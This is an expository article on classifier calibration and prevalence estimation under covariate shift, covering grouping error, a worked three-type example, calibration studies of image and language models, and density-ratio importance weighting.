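# Classifier calibration and prevalence estimation under covariate shift

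## What are calibration, prevalence estimation and covariate shift?

A probabilistic classifier, usually learned from past examples, takes the recorded facts about a case and returns a number between 0 and 1. This number represents the chance that the case is positive, for example that a patient has pneumonia or that a card payment is fraudulent. A classifier is calibrated if these numbers match frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive. Prevalence estimation, also called quantification, is finding the share of positives in a whole population, without necessarily knowing which cases they are. It often uses the same classifier. Both calibration and prevalence estimation become harder when people use the classifier on a population that differs from the one its examples came from. Covariate shift is one such difference, in which the mix of cases changes but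 cases with the same recorded facts keep the same chance of being positive.

Calibration, prevalence estimation and covariate shift developed in separate fields. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) traces calibration to the meteorology of the early 1970s. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), George Forman coined the term "quantification" to mean prevalence estimation in 2005. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) compares published definitions of "covariate shift" and identifies one that requires the probability of a positive given the features to change, although the term usually means that this probability stays the same.

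### Labels in one population, none in the other

The problem involves two populations, a source P and a target Q. In the source population, researchers know each case's features X (the recorded facts) and its label Y, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. In the target population, they know only the features. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, uses this setup and allows for target labels that arrive late or never. Late labels are common; a lender, for example, learns who defaults only years after granting the loan.

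People often want both a probability for each case and the overall prevalence from the same target data. In Moreo's example, a classifier reads chest X-rays to help doctors decide on treatment, and a pandemic then changes how common viral pneumonia is. A doctor needs a probability for the patient being treated, while an epidemiologist needs only the share of the population with the virus. González and colleagues list market research, the social sciences and ecological modelling as other fields where the goal is the aggregate figure.

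Prevalence is the share of positives in a population, written P(Y = 1) for the source and Q(Y = 1) for the target. People estimate the target prevalence because they expect it to differ from the source prevalence. If the two populations were identical, they could simply use the source prevalence.

### Scores and calibration

The posterior probability η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the true chance that a source case with features x is positive. It can't be observed because, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, the data contain only a 0 or 1 label for each case. With rich features, hardly any two cases are alike, so we can't estimate η(x) by counting the positives among identical cases. The classifier reports a score s(x), which may be a good or bad approximation of η(x).

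Calibration replaces the impossible check with a feasible one. Instead of grouping cases by their features, group them by their score. The classifier is calibrated under P if

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) = v for every value v that the score takes.

The definition includes "under P" because a score is calibrated with respect to a particular population. González and colleagues warn that one classifier generally cannot be calibrated for two samples if they differ in prevalence but have the same distribution of features within each class.

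Calibration is also a much weaker condition than s(x) = η(x). Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasts can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30% without contradiction, because each groups tomorrow with a different set of days. When a calibrated forecast is all one has, one can still act on it as if it were the true probability. In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. With the true probabilities, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. The same rule is best when only a calibrated forecast is available, and the two cases also share a best rule for any other set of losses.

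It is easy to slide from "calibrated" to "good", and the slide is a mistake. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a classifier gives every patient a score of 0.1. Among the cases with score 0.1, which is everybody, 10% are positive. Calibration is perfect and the classifier is useless: it cannot rank any patient above any other. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the standard way to separate the two qualities. Write c(v) for the actual share of positives among cases with score v. Then the mean squared difference between label and score splits into three parts:

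mean of (Y − s(X))² = Var(Y) − Var(c(s(X))) + mean of (s(X) − c(s(X)))².

The first part is the variance of the label, which doesn't depend on the classifier. The second, called sharpness, is large when the scores sort cases into groups with very different shares of positives. The third is the miscalibration. For the constant score above, the label variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and sharpness and miscalibration are both zero, so the error is 0.09. A perfect classifier would have a sharpness of 0.09 and no error.

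A slightly miscalibrated predictor can be more useful than a calibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a constant, calibrated 50% forecast of rain with a forecast that is almost always right but slightly off on the rare days when it gives a figure near 50%. The second forecast's expected payoff is at least as high in every decision problem.

### Measuring the error

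Real classifiers are seldom perfectly calibrated, so one needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the score and the share of positives at that score:

ECE = mean of |c(s(X)) − s(X)|.

The difficulty is that c has to be estimated from data. The common method sorts cases into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between the mean score and the share of positives in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. If half the cases in a bin have score 0.6 and are positive 70% of the time, and the other half have score 0.7 and are positive 60% of the time, both averages are 0.65 and the measured gap is zero. Sampling noise has the opposite effect, because chance alone produces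 gaps even when the score is perfectly calibrated. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the binned estimate as biased, typically upwards, and inconsistent, meaning that more data need not bring it to the true value.

Even the exact ECE can change sharply when the scores barely change. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one always negative and one always positive. If both have a score of 1/2, the ECE is 0. If the first score falls by a tiny amount ε and the second rises by ε, each score identifies a case whose label is certain, and the ECE jumps to 1/2 − ε, although the new scores are, if anything, better. A binned estimate for the new scores is 0 if the number of equal-width bins is odd and close to 1/2 if it is even. A published ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins as well as the classifier and the population, so small differences between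 two published values deserve little weight.

### Two ways for a population to change

Dataset shift is the general name for any difference between P and Q in the joint distribution of features and labels. With no restriction on the difference, the labelled source data would be of no help in the target. Useful theory starts by holding something fixed, and there are two natural candidates, because there are two ways to factor a joint distribution:

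P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes, Q(X) ≠ P(X), but the chance of a positive given the features stays the same, Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, the prevalence changes, Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but the distribution of features within each class stays the same, Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y).

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of covariate shift, in which hospital staff use a model trained on younger patients in an older population. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a disease affects 5% of people under 50 and 20% of people over 50 in both populations, and the over-50s make up one fifth of the source population and three fifths of the target. The risk at a given age is unchanged, but the prevalence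 rises from 8% to 14%, and the over-50s' share of people with the disease rises from half to six sevenths.

Label shift occurs, for example, when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but produces the same symptoms at both. Say a symptom appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A patient with the symptom has a 47% chance of having the disease if 10% of patients are sick, and a 77% chance if 30% are. The posterior probability changes even though the symptom is as common as before among the sick and among the healthy.

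A change in prevalence therefore does not identify the kind of shift, because it is part of the definition of label shift and also often results from covariate shift. Some shifts fit both definitions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions the case where the features fully determine the label. Suppose all positives fall in one range of a measurement and all negatives in another, with no overlap. Changing the proportion of positives then changes neither the distribution of the measurement within each class nor the probability of a positive at any given measurement. González and colleagues exclude such cases from covariate shift by requiring that the distribution of features within each class also change. The definitions here omit that requirement.

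### Does the label depend on the features, or the features on the label?

People usually choose between assuming covariate shift and label shift by asking whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) suggest that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is unrelated to how often each cause occurs, so a change in the causes gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. If the features cause the label, the mechanism is P(Y | X), which should stay the same when the distribution of features changes. This is covariate shift. Their example is predicting how cells splice genes from the genetic sequence, where the sequences differ between species but the splicing machinery is plausibly much the same. If the label causes the features, the mechanism is P(X | Y), which should stay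 the same when the distribution of labels changes. This is label shift. In handwriting, for example, the digit a person intends to write causes the image, and the way people draw a 7 doesn't depend on how often they write one.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues include the direction of causation in their definitions. They use the term covariate shift only when features cause labels, as in card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use prior probability shift only when labels cause features, as in medical diagnosis.

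A medical record holds possible causes of disease, such as age and smoking history, alongside effects of it, such as cough and fever. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out that when an outside change acts on the features, assuming covariate shift implicitly treats every feature as a cause. The assumption fails when some features are effects. For example, if smog makes healthy people cough, a cough becomes weaker evidence of infection, so P(Y | X) changes even though the disease has not.

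Covariate shift does not require the features to cause the class either. Suppose a clinic admits patients based only on their recorded symptoms. Among people with identical records, admission is unrelated to who is ill, so the probability of disease given the record is the same inside the clinic as outside. This is covariate shift by the definition above, which, like Tasche's, has no causal condition, even though disease causes symptoms and a simple reading would suggest label shift. It would not be covariate shift if the admitting doctor also used information that was not in the record.

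Hidden factors are the more serious problem. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no unobserved variable influences both features and label. Butler and colleagues observe that when there is such a variable, a change in how common it is can alter the features, the prevalence and the posterior probability together, even if every mechanism stays the same. They also describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Because the features have a different distribution there, investigators treat the problem as covariate shift and reweight the data to match, with little improvement. The real cause is that the second hospital's monitoring equipment produces different readings for the same patient, which changes the relation between readings and sepsis.

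Researchers disagree about how often real shifts fit either pure case. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in which both factors change were rarer than the pure kinds and "impossible to solve". Fourteen years later, Butler and colleagues, writing about healthcare, consider them "more common than not". Neither group counted cases, but the hospital examples make the later view more believable, at least in medicine. Covariate shift is best treated as an assumption that needs to be justified by how the data arose, and the causal story is part of that justification.

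### Density ratio, overlap and a small example

The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) measures how much more common the features x are in the target than in the source. A value of 2 means they are twice as common in the target. The ratio doesn't depend on labels, so the source features and unlabelled target cases are enough to estimate it.

Overlap means that every kind of case that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Tasche states this as absolute continuity, a condition from measure theory, which means that any set of feature values with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The source may still contain kinds of case that the target lacks. If the target includes people over 80 and the source data don't, overlap fails. We can still assume that people over 80 have the same chance of being positive in both populations, but we can't estimate that chance from the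 source data.

A population with three types of case is enough to illustrate most of the theory. Suppose the features reveal only which type a case belongs to.

| Type | Share of source | Share of target | Chance of a positive (both populations) | Density ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

This is covariate shift because the shares of the three types differ between the populations, while the chance of a positive within each type is the same. Overlap holds because the source contains all three types. The prevalence is 0.50 in the source and 0.62 in the target.

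## Why can a calibrated classifier lose its calibration when only the inputs change?

Covariate shift looks harmless to calibration, because a classifier that has learned the chance of a positive given the features has nothing to relearn. For a classifier that has learned it exactly, the argument is sound. Suppose that s(x) = η(x) for every x and that overlap holds. Then, for every score v that occurs in the target,

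Q(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) = mean of η(X) over target cases with score v

= mean of s(X) over the same cases = v.

The first line uses covariate shift, under which a target case with features x has the same chance η(x) of being positive as a source case with those features. The second line replaces η(X) with s(X), which equals v for every case in the group. Pampari and Ermon (2020) also observe, in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, that a classifier that could learn the true relationship would be calibrated on both populations.

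Real scores differ from η(x), and nobody could verify a match even if there were one. Labelled source data can only show that a score is calibrated, meaning that η(x) averages v over the source cases with score v. η(x) may be well above v for some of those cases and well below it for others. Covariate shift can change the proportions of these cases and so move the average away from v.

### The true rate at a given score

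Write E_P[ · | v] for a mean over the source cases with score v. When overlap holds, weighting source cases by the density ratio w turns a source mean into a target mean. The true rate of positives among target cases with score v is therefore

Q(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) = E_P[wη | v] / E_P[w | v].

The denominator is the factor by which the score v has become more common in the target. The covariance between w and η among source cases with score v is, by definition, E_P[wη | v] − E_P[w | v] E_P[η | v]. For a score that is calibrated on the source, E_P[η | v] = v. Substituting gives the error on the target:

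Q(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) − v = Cov_P(w, η | v) / E_P[w | v].

If the shift makes riskier cases more common among those with the same score, the covariance is positive and the score is too low for the target. If it makes safer cases more common, the covariance is negative and the score is too high. Even a large shift does not affect calibration if it changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of cases within each score.

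Take the three-type example and a coarse score that doesn't distinguish type A from type B. It is 0.4 for both and 0.9 for type C. In the source, A and B are equally common and have chances of 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4, so the score is perfectly calibrated. In the target there are seven Bs for every A, and the true rate in the merged group is

(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.55.

The covariance formula gives the same answer. The density ratios of A and B are 0.25 and 1.75, which average 1, and their covariance with the chances 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.15. The score of 0.4 is therefore 0.15 too low for four fifths of the target, and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.12. If A and B swapped their target shares, their combined true rate would be 0.25 and the score would be 0.15 too high. A target with 25% A, 25% B and 50% C would have a prevalence of 0.65 instead of the source's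 0.50, but the coarse score would still be perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a user of this score must call each case positive or negative, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The user should call a case positive when its chance of being positive is at least 0.5, so they call all the As and Bs negative because their shared score is below 0.5. Compared with someone who can tell the types apart, the user makes 8 extra mistakes per 100 source cases and 14 per 100 target cases, all on type B. Correcting the shared score to 0.55 would make the user call both types positive, leaving 6 extra mistakes per 100 target cases, all on type A. No further adjustment of the score can remove those 6. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that recalibrating is the best one can do with the score alone, but that the decisions are still not optimal when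 cases whose true chances lie on opposite sides of the threshold share a score.

The formula extends to scores that were miscalibrated from the start. With c(v) again standing for the source's share of positives at score v, the error on the target is

[c(v) − v] + Cov_P(w, η | v) / E_P[w | v].

The two terms can have opposite signs, so a classifier can have a smaller calibration error on the target than on the source. This happens with some recent image models.

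### Grouping error

The covariance is zero if all cases with the same score have the same true chance of being positive. Grouping error, called "grouping loss" in the literature, measures how far a score is from meeting this condition. At score v it is the variance of η(X) among the cases with that score, and averaging over scores gives a single figure for the classifier. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses it to complete the decomposition of a classifier's mean squared error into miscalibration, grouping error and an irreducible part due to the randomness of the labels. For the coarse score, the mean squared error on the source is 0.21. Miscalibration contributes nothing, grouping error contributes 0.032, and the other 0.178 would remain even if we knew η(x) exactly.

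Grouping error also limits how much calibration a given shift can destroy. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations (SD), so for a source-calibrated score

|error at v| ≤ SD_P(η | v) × SD_P(w | v) / E_P[w | v].

In the example, the bound is 0.2 × 0.75 / 1 = 0.15, which equals the error because w and η are perfectly correlated when there are only two types. Low grouping error protects against mild shifts. But if a shift makes some rare kind of case many times more common, the second factor can be so large that the bound guarantees little.

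Grouping error is hard to measure because it is the variance of something unobservable. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They take the cases with a given score, divide them into regions by their features, and compare the share of positives in each region. If the cases with score 0.7 split into two equal regions with shares of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping error at that score is at least 0.01. The true value may be higher because this comparison misses differences within a region. Chance differences between small regions inflate the raw estimate, as does the spread of scores within a bin when the scores are continuous, so the method subtracts both. It uses a decision tree to choose the regions on one half of the data and calculates the shares on the other half, so that any noise the tree fits doesn't inflate the estimate.

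They applied the method to 15 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping error on the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs. On ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping error. Recalibrating on ImageNet-R did not remove it. One network, ConvNeXt, then had a nearly perfect overall calibration curve but was strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. The results were similar for BART, a language model that sorted questions by topic, which had clear grouping error on five topics left out of its fine-tuning and no sign of any on the five topics included.

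The clean result on the source doesn't show that the classifier will stay calibrated when the inputs change, because kinds of case that are rare in the source contribute almost nothing to a variance computed there, and kinds that are absent contribute nothing. For example, a collection of photographs with hardly any tattoos can't show how well calibrated a classifier will be on tattoos.

### Four causes, and which of them more data can cure

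At least four different problems can move a calibration curve off the diagonal in the same way, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause. Collecting more labelled source data helps with only some of these problems.

**Grouping error in a well-fitted score.** The coarse score above is as good as any two-level score can be. A million more source cases would give a more precise estimate of the merged group's source rate of 0.4, but its target rate would still be 0.55. More data help only if someone uses them to train a finer model that separates A from B. They don't help if the score is coarse by design, as in a points system that sorts patients into a few risk bands.

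A classifier can lose its calibration because it fits badly where source data were thin. Pampari and Ermon illustrate this with simulated data. Source and target cases come from two bell-shaped distributions with different spreads, and the chance of a positive given the features is the same in both. They train a small neural network on a finite source sample, then recalibrate it on more source data with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to observed rates. After recalibration, between 70% and 80% of the source cases with scores from 0.7 to 0.8 are positive, as calibration requires. In the target, nearly 100% of the cases in that band are positive. Recalibration left the network worse calibrated on the target than it was before.

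Mathematically, this is grouping error again, because the badly fitted cases share their scores with cases whose true chance is different, but it is harder to detect. Suppose 1% of the source cases with a score of 0.5 belong to a rare group with a true chance of 0.9. The other 99% then have an average chance of 0.496, and the grouping error at that score is only 0.0016. Few validation sets are large enough to distinguish 0.496 from 0.5. If the rare group makes up half of the target cases with that score, the true rate there is 0.70. More source data can fix this kind of grouping error, provided that the model is flexible enough to use them, but the amount needed is large, since it takes 100,000 source cases with that score to obtain 1,000 from the rare group.

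If the source contains no cases of some kind, η(x) has no definite value for them. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state as a lemma that the average of η(x) over a target containing such cases is then arbitrary. Suppose the target also contains a type D that the source lacks, that the coarse score for D is 0.4, and that D is as common in the target as A and B together. The true rate at 0.4 could then be anything from 0.275 to 0.775, and more data from the same source would not narrow this range.

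Source and target data alone, even with target labels, cannot determine whether type D is still covariate shift, because there is no source rate to compare with the target rate. Chen and Xia address this by matching each target case to nearby source cases and comparing the labels of the matched pairs. The result is well defined, but it depends on the chosen measure of distance between cases.

If **P(Y | X) changes**, the shift isn't covariate shift, and even a score equal to the source's η(x) loses its calibration. In the earlier example of label shift, the probability that a patient with a certain symptom had the disease rose from 47% to 77%. With more source data, we would only estimate the outdated 47% more precisely. The faulty sepsis model is another example, since the second hospital had different monitoring equipment. Restoring calibration requires labels from the target or knowledge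 of how the relation between X and Y has changed.

When the cause is grouping error or a poor fit, and overlap holds, another option is to reweight the source data to resemble the target, which needs no new labels. Reweighting does not help with the other two causes.

### How much calibration do image classifiers lose?

Most measurements come from image classifiers with many classes. Researchers usually take the classifier's confidence in its top-ranked class as the score and count a case as positive if that class is correct. The formulas above also apply here if η(x) is defined as the probability that the top-ranked class is correct.

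Later studies of this kind followed the design of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained networks on the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies of the test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. They also trained a network to predict clicks on 37 million online advertisements from the company Criteo, and simulated change over time by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values. The table gives the median expected calibration error over the altered versions of each test set, with the upper quartile in brackets. Temperature scaling recalibrates a network by dividing its raw outputs by a single number chosen on source data. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

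| Test data | Plain network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet, distorted | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Criteo, randomised | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Recalibration on source data helped on the images, although the error still grew with the intensity of the distortion, but it made the results worse on the advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on the source data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

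The networks of 2019 were overconfident, but later ones often are not. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image models with three newer ones on ImageNet, 95 distorted versions of it, and two collections of new photographs. On ordinary ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. The newer ConvNeXt had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs gathered by the original procedure, the older models' errors rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while the newer models' errors fell by between 0.022 and 0.037.

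Hekler and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shift raising confidence relative to accuracy in every model, which partly cancelled the newer models' initial underconfidence. These two effects are the two terms of the extended formula, with opposite signs. This hardly counts as robustness, because the cancellation disappears once the initial underconfidence is corrected. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, another of the newer models, it raised calibration error under the two strongest levels of distortion by 0.018 and 0.034. The newer models also lost their advantage when Hekler and colleagues retrained them on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, where calibration error rose along with classification error for every model. They suggest that the earlier resilience came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar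 images rather than from the design of the networks, which fits the idea that sparse data are a large part of the problem.

The largest losses are in satellite imagery. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted simple classifiers for four tasks on 15 pretrained image models and a baseline with random, untrained filters. They then degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean images the average calibration error was 0.03 to 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to about 0.7 for the pretrained models and reached 0.82 for the baseline, while mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15. Motion blur did far less harm, and at medium severity 13 of the 16 models still had calibration errors below 0.2. When calibration failed, the models were almost always overconfident. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per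 task, did not correct this.

The models' calibration error on clean images was almost unrelated to their calibration error under medium cloud. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. This isn't surprising given the covariance formula, because a source-calibrated score's calibration curve on the source data doesn't depend on how η varies among inputs with the same score.

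### Are these shifts covariate shifts?

The image distortions that Ovadia and colleagues call covariate shift fit that term only with reservations, though the usage is common. A distorted image keeps the label of the original, but the clean source data contain few or no images like it. Overlap is therefore doubtful, and the assumption that P(Y | X) stays the same can't be tested where it matters. Heavy distortion can also change P(Y | X) outright. An almost uniformly white satellite image probably shows snow in clean data, but could show anything under simulated cloud. Lehmann and colleagues more carefully call their shifts "covariate to the extent that the label remains recoverable". At their highest severity, cloud covers the whole image, so the label is probably not recoverable for many images.

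The Criteo test more clearly violates the condition that only the inputs change, because replacing a feature with a random value cuts its link with the label. A value that used to signal a likely click now also appears on advertisements to which it was assigned at random, so it becomes weaker evidence of a click. The harm temperature scaling did in this test belongs under the fourth cause.

ImageNet-V2 is a better candidate because its makers tried to repeat the original procedure. ImageNet-A, the other photographic collection that Hekler and colleagues used, consists of images picked because an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. If every image fully determines its label, this is still selection on features, and therefore covariate shift. It is then close to the worst covariate shift one could design for ResNet-50, since it keeps only images for which the network's top-ranked class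 is wrong. If some images are ambiguous, the selection also depends on the label, and P(Y | X) changes.

Studies of naturally occurring shifts are more realistic, but they isolate covariate shift no better. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and stained tissue. The shifts come from new scanners, new staining protocols, new places and new subgroups of each class. In four of the eight tasks, the prevalence of the classes also changes, which can happen under either covariate or label shift. A new scanner or stain raises the same concern as the sepsis monitors, because the same tissue now produces a different image. The study is therefore weak evidence about covariate shift in particular, though it is good evidence about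 what happens in deployment.

In the paper's experiments, recalibration held up best under shift when the recalibration data included a small number of images of textures unrelated to the task. Among models without recalibration, the best calibrated were those trained with two penalties on confident predictions. On two of the tasks, they had half the calibration error of models trained the ordinary way. Adding the texture images and training with the penalties both often worsened calibration on the source data. This would be expected if both methods work by making the classifier less confident everywhere, which offsets the overconfidence caused by the shift. The gain would then depend on the next shift also causing overconfidence.

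Label shift can also be mistaken for covariate shift. Moreo cites a 2023 calibration method for classifiers trained on roughly balanced classes and used where a few classes dominate. Its inventors call this setting covariate shift, but Moreo considers it label shift because only the class frequencies have changed.

### Language models

When a language model answers questions, the score is its confidence in an answer, and a positive is a correct answer. If the features are the question and answer together, and the grading rule is fixed, whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which collection the question came from. Switching to a different collection of questions is therefore a more convincing example of covariate shift than distorting images, though some collections, such as mathematics and trivia, overlap poorly.

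Several papers from 2026 test calibration methods under such shifts. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a correction to a model's confidence that was learned on one question set and applied to another. The correction still lowered the calibration error by about 14 percentage points on average compared with the raw confidence, but it worked less well than one learned on the set it was applied to. Transfer was weakest to and from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a shift from one group of languages to another, where the proposed method has a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. A variant that was strong without a shift did worse than the token probabilities when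 it was transferred between two sets of mathematics problems.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) isolates the change of questions most cleanly, because it trains on PopQA, tests on the general-knowledge set TriviaQA and keeps the answer format the same. The best method had an average error of 0.067, while label smoothing, a standard training technique that discourages extreme confidence, reached errors as high as 1.0, the worst possible value. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model's confidence on mathematics and tests it on science and trivia questions, where the calibration curve still departs visibly from the diagonal. Together, the four papers establish that calibration transfers imperfectly between question sets. They are a poor guide to how much calibration a typical model loses, because each promotes its own method and focuses on outperforming rival methods after the shift.

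Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistently it answered when asked again. Over all the questions, the calibration curve was close to the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping error was under 2% of the total squared error, but this estimate is a lower bound and averages over the mix of people in the test, so its small size doesn't show that the model would stay calibrated on a different mix. If users asked mainly about Indian and Chinese people, the model's confidence would be badly off, even though it would answer each question as well as before.

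## Can unlabelled data from the new population restore calibration?

Under covariate shift with overlap, the source labels give the rate of positives for each kind of case, and unlabelled target data give the new frequency of each kind. In principle, this is enough to recalibrate a score for the target. The standard method, importance weighting, counts each labelled source case w(x) times so that the weighted source sample has the target's mix of cases. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces the method to Shimodaira (2000).

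### How weighting works

The first step is to estimate the density ratio. Take equal numbers of source and target cases, mark each one with the population it came from, and train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to predict that mark from the features. If g(x) is the chance that a case with features x in this pool came from the source, Bayes' theorem gives

w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x).

If the two samples differ in size, multiply the result by the number of source cases divided by the number of target cases.

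The second step is to refit the calibration map, the function that turns old scores into new ones, using the weighted source cases. When there are only a few distinct scores, the new value for each is the weighted share of positives, Σ wY / Σ w, among the source cases with that score. The table shows both steps for 1,000 cases from each population in the three-type example.

| Type | Source cases | Source positives | Target cases | g | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted positives |
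|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 400 | 240 | 700 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 700 | 420 |
| C | 200 | 180 | 200 | 0.50 | 1 | 200 | 180 |

The coarse score is 0.4 for both A and B. Together they have 440 weighted positives among 800 weighted cases, so their new score is 0.55, which is their true rate in the target. Type C stays at 0.9, and the calibration error on the target falls from 0.12 to 0. The new score is right only for this target, and on the source it is 0.15 too high for A and B.

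The discriminator needs the features as well as the score. A score of 0.4 is equally common in both populations, so a discriminator trained only on the score could not separate them. It would give every case a weight of 1 and leave the score at 0.4. Even a perfectly calibrated discriminator can give the wrong weights. If it has grouping error of its own, it replaces w with an average over cases it does not distinguish.

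Weighting also works with calibration methods that choose a map by minimising an average loss, such as isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Let m be the map and ℓ the loss, for example the squared difference between the new score and the label. The average that matters is the one over the target, where there are no labels. Pampari and Ermon prove that it equals a weighted average over the source:

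mean target loss = Σ ℓ(m(s(x)), y) Q(y | x) Q(x)

= Σ ℓ(m(s(x)), y) P(y | x) w(x) P(x)

= E_P[w(X) ℓ(m(s(X)), Y)].

The sums run over all features x and labels y, and become integrals for continuous features. The second line uses covariate shift to replace Q(y | x) with P(y | x), and overlap to replace Q(x) with w(x)P(x). If overlap fails, the second line omits target cases with no source counterpart, so the weighted loss covers only the rest of the target.

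Pampari and Ermon returned to the simulated data on which isotonic regression had worsened calibration on the target. When they weighted the regression by the true density ratios, calibration came close to what they achieved with target labels. They also tested a network trained on one collection of handwritten digits, which classified digits from another collection with 70% accuracy. Temperature scaling weighted by estimated density ratios came close to the result with target labels there too.

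### What weighting costs

A weighted average is noisier than an ordinary one, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted labels that would give about the same precision. For n labels it is (Σ w)² / Σ w². Since the weights average 1 over the source, this is approximately

n / E_P[w²].

In the three-type example, E_P[w²] = 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 1.75² + 0.2 × 1² = 1.45, so 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 1,000 / 1.45 ≈ 690.

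That loss is mild compared with the one in the earlier example, where a rare group makes up 1% of the source cases with a score of 0.5 but half of the target cases with that score. Members of the group have a weight of 50 and the other cases a weight of about 0.5, so the mean squared weight is about 25. Weighting still gives the correct rate of 0.70 on average, but 10,000 labels at that score give only about as much precision as 400 unweighted labels.

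The loss of effective labels compounds when many features shift. If 20 independent features each shifted as much as the types do here, E_P[w²] would be 1.45 to the power of 20, or about 1,700, and 1,000 labels would count as less than one. More generally, Pampari and Ermon show that the upper bound on the variance of the weighted loss grows with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In its simplest version, this divergence is E_P[w²]. Pampari and Ermon therefore estimate the ratio from a network's internal features instead of the raw inputs.

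Overlap does not guarantee a usable effective sample size. If a feature is normally distributed with the same mean in both populations, every target value can also occur in the source, yet E_P[w²] is infinite when the target's variance is at least twice the source's. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* develops an estimator for density ratios that have no upper limit. A better estimate of the ratio reduces the error in the weights, but source labels remain scarce in the tails.

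A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0, which ignores the shift, and 1, which corrects for it fully. In the three-type example, taking square roots moves the merged group's score to 0.49 instead of 0.55, and 1,000 labels then count as about 860. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on unknowns such as the severity of the shift, the noise in the labels and the accuracy of the estimated ratio.

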